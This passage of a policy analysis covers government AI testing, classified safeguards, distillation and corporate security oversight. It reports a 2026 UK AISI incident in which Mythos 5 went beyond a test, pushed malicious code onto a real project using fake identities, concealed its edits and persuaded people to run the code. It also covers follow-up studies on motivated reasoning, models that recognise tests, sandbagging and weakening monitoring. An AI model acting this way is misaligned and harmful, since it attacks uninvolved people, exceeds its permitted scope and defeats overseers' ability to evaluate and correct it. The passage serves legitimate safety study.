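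The list of trusted partners is also unknown. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A thief who can't get into the developer's network may try a hospital that has the same model, which is a reasonable case for hiding the partners' names but not the criteria for choosing them.

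Mingyan Liu makes two proposals for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The first addresses the fact that the NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors to check the evaluations, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The assessors would come from the federally funded research centres, non-profit bodies that do technical work under long-term government contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Liu accepts that this would add time and cost, but considers it manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

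The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so a developer could not buy a favourable result. But the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, and the Defense Department wants to use the models. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but they seem less likely to resist a sponsor that wanted a particular answer, so it might be better to let Congress or an inspector general see their reports too.

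Liu's second proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what the partners do. This proposal has few drawbacks. It would let a hospital or a bank find out whether it could apply, and it would give a developer a public standard to cite when a customer asks why a competitor got the model first. Neither of Liu's proposals would extend the process to models used only internally.

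### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

Testing can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to find a protected piece of data. Seven models attempted the task, with 122 runs in total. UK AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that the models had access to the open internet, as a human attacker would, and that the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests were off. Both conditions were common in such evaluations.

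On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. During one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had turned from the simulated network to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had submitted malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. The maintainer rejected the submission. UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

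UK AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, included such actions. In another incident, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

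The testers had given Mythos 5 its internet connection, so it did not escape. UK AISI blamed itself for part of what followed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. This only partly explains the behaviour, because the model also went beyond what was permitted in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because UK AISI had previously thought that unnecessary for models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend). It had also accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

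A stunt to show off the developers' new tools seems unlikely, since the discovery came from a government body that published its own mistakes along with the models' behaviour. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had suspected one.

Other testers have made similar errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during evaluations that one partner had built. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. Meta disclosed a comparable case in August 2026. UK AISI reported that in one of its own tests, which a configuration error had made impossible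 to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The model did no damage.

After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and changed how it designed them. The pause was the right decision, but it shows that a single accident can interrupt government testing for weeks while companies continue to build models.

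A company that lends out a model without its safeguards should therefore ask CAISI or the NSA the same questions it would ask a contractor handling dangerous materials. The written terms should cover which outside systems the model can reach, who monitors it while it runs, and who warns the victims if something goes wrong, and should give the developer access to the records afterwards. UK AISI and Anthropic had to agree on access after the event. They let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. They also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the case.

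### What the follow-up tests found

It was unclear from the incident whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood its situation. In its reasoning, it described the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore replayed the case in a simulation for UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test.

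With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still continued attacking in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same kind of gap between their answers and their actions.

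Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which the model needed to believe in order to continue. Because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, they suggest more tentatively that training had rewarded finishing the task too strongly.

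Researchers tested eight models in simulations of 100 invented scenarios in which a model could attack an uninvolved party to solve its task.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
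| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's score less reassuring than it looks. A model that holds back because an attack is too difficult may attempt it when it becomes easier, or a more capable successor may attempt it.

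### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the models behaving well because they recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

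The problem of models acting differently when they suspect a test is growing. In one audit, by Anthropic's own scoring, its newer Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlighted the 43% figure and complained that Anthropic said little about how much, or in which direction, the model's behavior changed. The complaint is fair, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test is much more worrying than one that becomes careless because it thinks nothing is real.

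How much this damages government testing depends on what the testers want to know. CAISI and the NSA mostly measure what a model can do. A model that writes a working exploit has that ability, whether or not it knew about the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because some models can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists it among the ways a model might appear less dangerous than it is. A model that sandbagged on the NSA's benchmark could fall below the threshold and never count as covered. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty noticing because the benchmark is secret.

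Test awareness makes results less reliable, especially when testers want to know what a model will choose to do, as UK AISI did after July. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Bad behaviour is still significant evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss it on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated. A company can make the results more useful by asking testers to report separately on runs with and without voiced suspicion, although a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

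The usual fallback is to monitor the model after release, often by having a second model read its actions and reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Limits on which networks and accounts a model can reach do not depend on reading its reasoning correctly, so a company should set them before giving the model to a tester, a trusted partner or its own engineers.

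## Using classified knowledge to build safeguards and prevent theft

If a test shows that a model can reveal dangerous information about weapons, the company must stop its customers from obtaining it. This is difficult when the most dangerous facts are classified. An agency that listed exactly what to block would give the company part of a guide to building the weapon. The company also can't send the agency millions of conversations to check for suspicious ones, because it has promised its users privacy.

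A company can try to assess a model's weapons risks using only public information. OpenAI did this for its 2024 model o1 and concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. But OpenAI added that it could not assess certain steps in the process without classified data, and that a full evaluation would need the Energy Department's involvement. The steps it could not test may well be the ones that stop most people from developing such weapons.

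### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA found a way to work together despite both kinds of secrecy. Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, trying to get dangerous answers out of it as an attacker would. NNSA then gave Anthropic its list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

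Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. To test it, Anthropic needed conversations with known labels, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency's experts checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. Anthropic considered the gap between a security agency and a private company harder to bridge than any technical problem.

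In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The second result is weaker than it sounds. CDO Magazine reported that the test used 300 prompts. If all the figures come from that test, about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. That leaves about 80 benign prompts. With no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. According to Axios, Anthropic drew on the same list to train and test the classifier, so the test was probably easier than real traffic.

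Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real conversations. It wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, when the news had made people curious about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a good sign, but a patient spy would avoid the deliberately alarming prompts that red-teamers write. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic, and it could not have calculated a detection rate because nobody knows how many genuine attempts the classifier missed.

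### What the rates mean when harmful requests are rare

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost no real conversations are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects in a month, and that 100 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. At the measured detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of these attempts and miss five. The test was too small to establish the false-alarm rate, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

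| Assumed false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Real attempts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |

If reviewing each flag takes five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1% means more than 800 hours of work a month, or about five full-time staff, and a rate of 3.7% means more than 3,000 hours.

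A second stage of checking makes flags much more reliable. If Anthropic's summarising tool cleared 95% of the 10,000 false alarms without losing any real attempts, 500 would remain, and about one flag in six would be real. A company that copies only the classifier would therefore copy only half of the safeguard. It should also never close an account or call the FBI because of a single flag.

Coverage matters as much as accuracy. If the classifier screened only a tenth of the traffic, it would catch nine or ten of the 100 attempts, however well it performed in testing.

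### Copying the method

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with other large developers, so that any of them could build a similar safeguard with NNSA. There is little public sign that they have. In January 2026 the Forum published the results of workshops with nuclear security experts. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that the work dealt with the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, and avoided weapons design, which would have required highly classified information. It mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard, linking to Anthropic's as an example. The Forum's *Publications* page lists papers on biology, cyber risks and AI agents from 2026, but no shared nuclear classifier.

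Other developers could have copied Anthropic's nuclear filter privately. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group publishes material on nuclear risks only after experts have reviewed it, because a publication could itself help an attacker. OpenAI also works with NNSA, whose Los Alamos laboratory began running the company's models on a classified supercomputer in 2025. But NNSA (2025) described that as a research project, and it isn't evidence that ChatGPT has such a filter. Anthropic presumably can't share NNSA's indicators without permission, so other companies may have received a description of the method without the list of indicators it needs.

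To use the method for another risk, a company needs an agency that, like NNSA, knows more about its field than the company does, can express that knowledge as indicators the company's staff are allowed to read, and has people to keep checking the labels.

This approach only partly suits biology and chemistry. The government's experts are spread over several agencies and a lot of dangerous science is published, so a company can get further with its own specialists. The Forum points out that these fields contain knowledge that is harmful in itself, which gives filters specific content to detect. Someone planning a nuclear attack needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is much harder to get than information. A nuclear filter is therefore probably most useful against a government that has the material but lacks a design, while a biological filter might stop a wider range of people. A biological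 filter would also affect more legitimate users, because medical students and vaccine researchers ask similar questions every day.

Classified indicators of misuse would work least well for cyber. A bank testing its own network and a criminal attacking that network may ask a model for the same code, and the conversation may not show who owns the network. The indicators would also go out of date as new flaws appeared. A developer would do better to check who its customers are and give its strongest cyber tools only to those it has verified. The NSA could still help by describing the habits of particular hacking groups.

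### Protecting the company

Agencies also use secret knowledge to help a company protect itself. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a court filing also describes Alfozan using an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company said it expected to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false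 identities".

Much of the necessary protection is ordinary security work that doesn't require an intelligence agency. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of complaints that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI responded that it stores its most sensitive work separately, with restricted access, and that the shared code does not contain the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one source.

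Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used the research organisation RAND's scale of five security levels. At that time no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top two levels are meant to stop states, whose intelligence services are harder to keep out. Belfield thought companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach those levels.

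The June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, offers such help. Section 4(c) gave the officials responsible 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. As White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out, the help may include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
- vetting of staff
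- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The word "may" leaves the choice to the agencies. The memorandum gives companies no enforceable right to this help, which also depends on available funds. Section 4(c) leaves out the FBI, which would investigate a theft, so a company should set up contact with the bureau separately.

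A threat briefing can be as simple as the NSA telling AI companies that a foreign group is preparing to attack them, and which addresses or techniques to look for in their logs. In 2024 the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times that it was forming close partnerships with a small number of AI companies for this purpose. OpenAI has advertised for a head of industrial security to receive government warnings and pass them to the right teams, according to a copy of the job notice on Glynn Capital's job board.

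### Clearances and secure rooms

Some warnings are classified, so the company needs people with security clearances to receive them. With a clearance, the government allows a named person to see secrets up to a certain level if their work requires it. The company also needs approval for its premises. Highly classified documents must stay in a specially built room, called a SCIF, that the government has accredited.

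Both OpenAI and Anthropic have built up staff for classified work. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* notice describes a "high-volume" queue of clearances, briefings and visits, suggesting that more than a handful of employees are involved. OpenAI has also sought people to help build secure facilities and get them accredited. In its *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* notice, Anthropic offered $220,000 to $340,000 for someone to run its government security programme, and linked the job to working with agencies to test models for weapons risks. According to a later notice, Anthropic holds facility clearances for work with the defence industry and the intelligence agencies.

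Much of this work supports classified contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the government may have nobody cleared to receive a secret warning. Even at a large company, the wrong people may be cleared. If only the chief executive and a lawyer have clearances, they might learn how a foreign service plans to enter a data centre but be forbidden to tell the engineer who runs it. The company should seek clearance for at least one engineer with the authority to change its systems. It should also ask for an unclassified instruction with each warning, such as to replace a certain device by Friday. Anthropic's staff could act on NNSA's indicators in much the same way, without learning the secrets behind them.

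### Vetting and foreign staff

Vetting is the most contentious form of help. Companies can hire private investigators to vet applicants, but in California, where most frontier developers are based, applicants must consent and can request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

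This would spare the company from holding secret files, but it is harder on the employee. Anthropic and NNSA could run artificial prompts through their classifier and correct its mistakes, but an engineer who loses access to a model because of a secret file can't correct the file, and the employer can't judge it. A company that receives such recommendations should still make the decision itself and let the engineer request a second review.

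Just Security responds to critics who find vetting intrusive by arguing that most employees need only a check of their legal status and of official watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons tests would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest and most continuous checks. This seems proportionate, provided the company doesn't move everyone into the top group as a precaution.

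Foreign employees have reason to worry about being shut out of frontier models altogether. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company's foreign staff lost access too. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at all US companies, until the industry objected. By one 2023 estimate, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad. A general ban would therefore damage the companies it was meant to protect, and China would gladly hire some of the people who left.

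A person's contacts and conduct are also a better guide to risk than nationality. If the account in the Alfozan case is right, questions about foreign contacts might have uncovered the relationship with the Saudi royal. A nationality rule would have excluded every Saudi employee and missed an American with the same contacts. But existing law limits how far companies can apply this principle. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the US counts as an export, and US policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep some staff away from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers. Such restrictions would fall mostly on Chinese researchers, even if they covered only a few jobs.

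### The advisory on copying model outputs

Vetting and secure rooms do not stop someone from copying a model by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

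The agencies said the Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the companies used pools of accounts and cheap resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. DeepSeek prompted models to explain their reasoning step by step, because a student model learns more from reasoning than from answers alone. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

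The agencies were specific about methods and models but much less certain about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that this does not mean the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on the country's AI development. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American developers also face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission.

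It is unclear how much of this came from secret intelligence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, earlier in the year. The government may have contributed mainly by combining the companies' evidence, since each developer sees only its own accounts. The White House had promised in April to share information about distillation, a plan that left Lawfare "underwhelmed". The September advisory was more practical. For example, it told companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and for groups of accounts that behave alike.

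The agencies also suggested giving suspected copiers slightly worse answers without telling them, because a copier who knew would switch to another account. As with the nuclear classifier, the difficulty is that most heavy users are legitimate, so even a low error rate could leave many paying customers with worse answers and no way to find out. A company should first limit the suspect account's volume or ask the customer for proof of identity. It should secretly degrade answers only after a person has reviewed several independent signs of copying, and never where somebody might rely on the answer for a medical or safety decision.

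The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published a brief on distillation in February 2026, so SecureWorld is a little too pessimistic when it doubts that competing developers have an established way to share what they find. It is unclear whether this channel reaches the resellers.

### Dependence on the state

A company that relies on agencies for warnings, clearances and vetting has more to lose when it disagrees with them. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which also cover military use. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute could therefore keep that help, but only if an official allowed it.

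Closer ties between developers and national-security bodies can also increase the risk of theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models could become a target once they are collected in federal systems.

Refusing an intelligence agency's help would probably be worse than relying on it. No private supplier can match an agency's knowledge of what a foreign intelligence service is planning, and a company can accept a warning without giving the agency its model weights. The company can also limit its dependence by doing ordinary security work itself, such as controlling who can read its code and verifying job applicants' identities, so that it suffers less if the briefings stop.

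## Security advisers and directors inside the company

A company can make little use of an agency's advice and warnings if its leaders can't judge them, so Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited people with security experience. The powers of these recruits differ greatly, since a company can ignore an adviser but a committee of directors may be able to stop a release. Foreign-owned defence contractors go further by having directors whom the government must approve and the owners can rarely dismiss.

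### Anthropic's advisory council

On August 27, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. David Cohen was a former deputy director of the CIA, Dave Luber was a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, and Patrick Shanahan was a former acting defence secretary. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty had run the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump, and Jill Hruby had run it under Biden. Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, were former senators. The others were Christopher Fonzone, formerly the top lawyer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence; Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, who had advised congressional leaders; and Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security.

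The first stated task of Anthropic's council was to find "high-impact applications" of AI for the US and its close allies, in fields from cyber security to intelligence analysis. Members would also deepen the company's partnerships with government and support industry standards for responsible use. The announcement gave them no right to see test results and no role in release decisions. It mentioned Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and the Claude Gov models the company builds only for national-security customers.

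Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way for Anthropic to keep its place in a lucrative market. Reuters described the aim as deeper ties with Washington. Both descriptions are fair, and neither describes oversight. The council doesn't seem to have protected Anthropic much, since the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk within about six months. Anthropic has not published what the members advised during that dispute.

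Security advisers and directors can still be useful to a company that wants to reduce risk. Two former heads of the NNSA will know what the agency could share about nuclear weapons and whom to ask for it. For a council to provide some oversight, the company would have to show it the test results before a release, and the board would have to respond to the council's advice in writing.

Fontaine had a stronger position than the other members because he also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to select members of its board of directors.

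### A security officer with a clearance

A cleared security officer has less prestige than a former senator but usually knows far more about what happens inside the company. *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, published by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that checks how contractors protect secrets, describes the job at companies under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The officer carries out the security rules from day to day, advises a committee of the board, and must make sure that DCSA hears of any known attempt to break the rules. The officer may therefore have to report their own employer to the government, which nobody on Anthropic's council has to do.

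The officer's authority normally covers secret documents, buildings and visitors. It doesn't cover a model that can write exploits unless the company widens the job to include unreleased models. If the company does so, the officer should report to the board as well as to the chief executive, who may be eager to launch the model and can retaliate against an employee who objects.

### A former NSA director on OpenAI's board

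In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command, to its board. OpenAI (2024) expected him to help it protect its supercomputers, model weights and customers' data, and understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks.

A director can question executives, read the board's papers and vote. But Nakasone has only one vote out of about ten, and a director at most companies also owes duties to shareholders. A former NSA director can judge whether the company protects its model weights well and how a foreign intelligence service would use a hacking model, but a career in signals intelligence is less help in deciding whether a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test.

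### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Nakasone has more influence as a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, around the time its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Nakasone; Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

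The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit company, which is controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under those conditions, the committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On those matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. Delaware's attorney general set closely matching conditions (Delaware News, 2025).

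The committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. But the chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The state doesn't choose or approve the committee's members. The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the California attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but doesn't require the attorney general's consent. Disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court.

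Nakasone and D'Angelo were still members in August 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. Paul Christiano joined them in September. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both the foundation and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes his role at the company as that of a non-voting observer.

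The difference matters because almost everyone else sits on both boards, so the people meant to supervise the company also run it. California's conditions gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only the foundation. Christiano's appointment may satisfy this requirement. But the memorandum refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI's *Our structure* described an existing director moving to serve only the foundation, which would have reduced the overlap instead of adding someone outside it.

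#### Has the committee used its power?

In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a model, citing the confidentiality of its work (Fortune, 2025). Kolter later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that nobody has disclosed which models were delayed or why. The testimony is still better evidence than exists for any other arrangement of this kind at an AI developer.

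OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Management may well have made that decision without the committee, in which case it is evidence of OpenAI's caution but not of the committee's power.

OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's own responders had worked out on June 27 that some suspicious behaviour came from the evaluation, but they saw no need to halt it. On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the decision to resume, though a committee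 responsible for safety would presumably want to know.

A power to halt releases would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the model. The approval right may be broader, since the committee's mandate covers "model development and deployment". But OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety or security action. It should state explicitly that the right covers large evaluations and internal use.

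The other weakness is a lack of staff. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee therefore depends on briefings from the executives it supervises, and OpenAI's executives took a week to learn that the company's models were behind the attack. Even two or three engineers who could read incident records directly would make a large difference. The foundation doesn't need the company's permission to get them, because the memorandum requires the company to supply the people and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree.

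### Government-approved directors at defence contractors

A company needs a facility clearance to work on classified US government projects. If a foreign owner could access the classified information or influence the work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants or continues the clearance only after the company reduces that risk, often by signing an agreement that changes its board. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, counted about 400 companies under such agreements, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. Former spies, military officers and law enforcement officials fill many of the posts on these boards.

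The three main agreements differ in how much power they take from the owner. The table draws on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and 2023 material from NDIA, a defence industry association.

| Agreement | Foreign owner's position | Who appoints the approved directors | What they can block | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to board seats | The company or its owner nominates; DCSA approves | The owner's access to classified and export-controlled information | Board seats and a voice in the business |
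| Special security agreement | Control of the company | The same, but they must outnumber the owner's directors | The same; the company itself may need special permission to see the most secret material | Board seats and the rights of ownership |
| Proxy agreement | Control of the company | The owner chooses the first three and they nominate their successors; DCSA approves all of them | Almost any business decision | Approval of a few major steps, such as a merger, a sale of most assets or a bankruptcy filing |

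Each agreement also creates a government security committee of the board, made up of the approved directors and executives with clearances. This committee learns about the secret work, while directors who represent the owner do not. The company's security officer and a second officer responsible for controlled technology advise the committee. In its guidance, DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (2009), told the outside directors to represent U.S. national security interests.

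The company pays these directors, known as proxy holders, which would normally make them easy to influence. DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a model contract, limits this problem. The proxy holders negotiate their pay with the owner before they start, report it to DCSA, and keep the same terms for as long as they serve. The owner can dismiss them only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or with DCSA's permission if they break the agreement. The owner may veto a proposed successor without giving a reason, but after three vetoes in a row the third nominee gets the post if DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals with good cause. The proxy holders meet at least four times a year, report to DCSA annually and let it read their minutes and correspondence.

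The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can demand similar arrangements from companies that do no secret work. The Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) explains that CFIUS has jurisdiction over any transaction that could give a foreigner control of a US business, and that a 2018 law extended that jurisdiction to some smaller investments. CFIUS settlements often include a government-approved security director, and sometimes an outside monitor.

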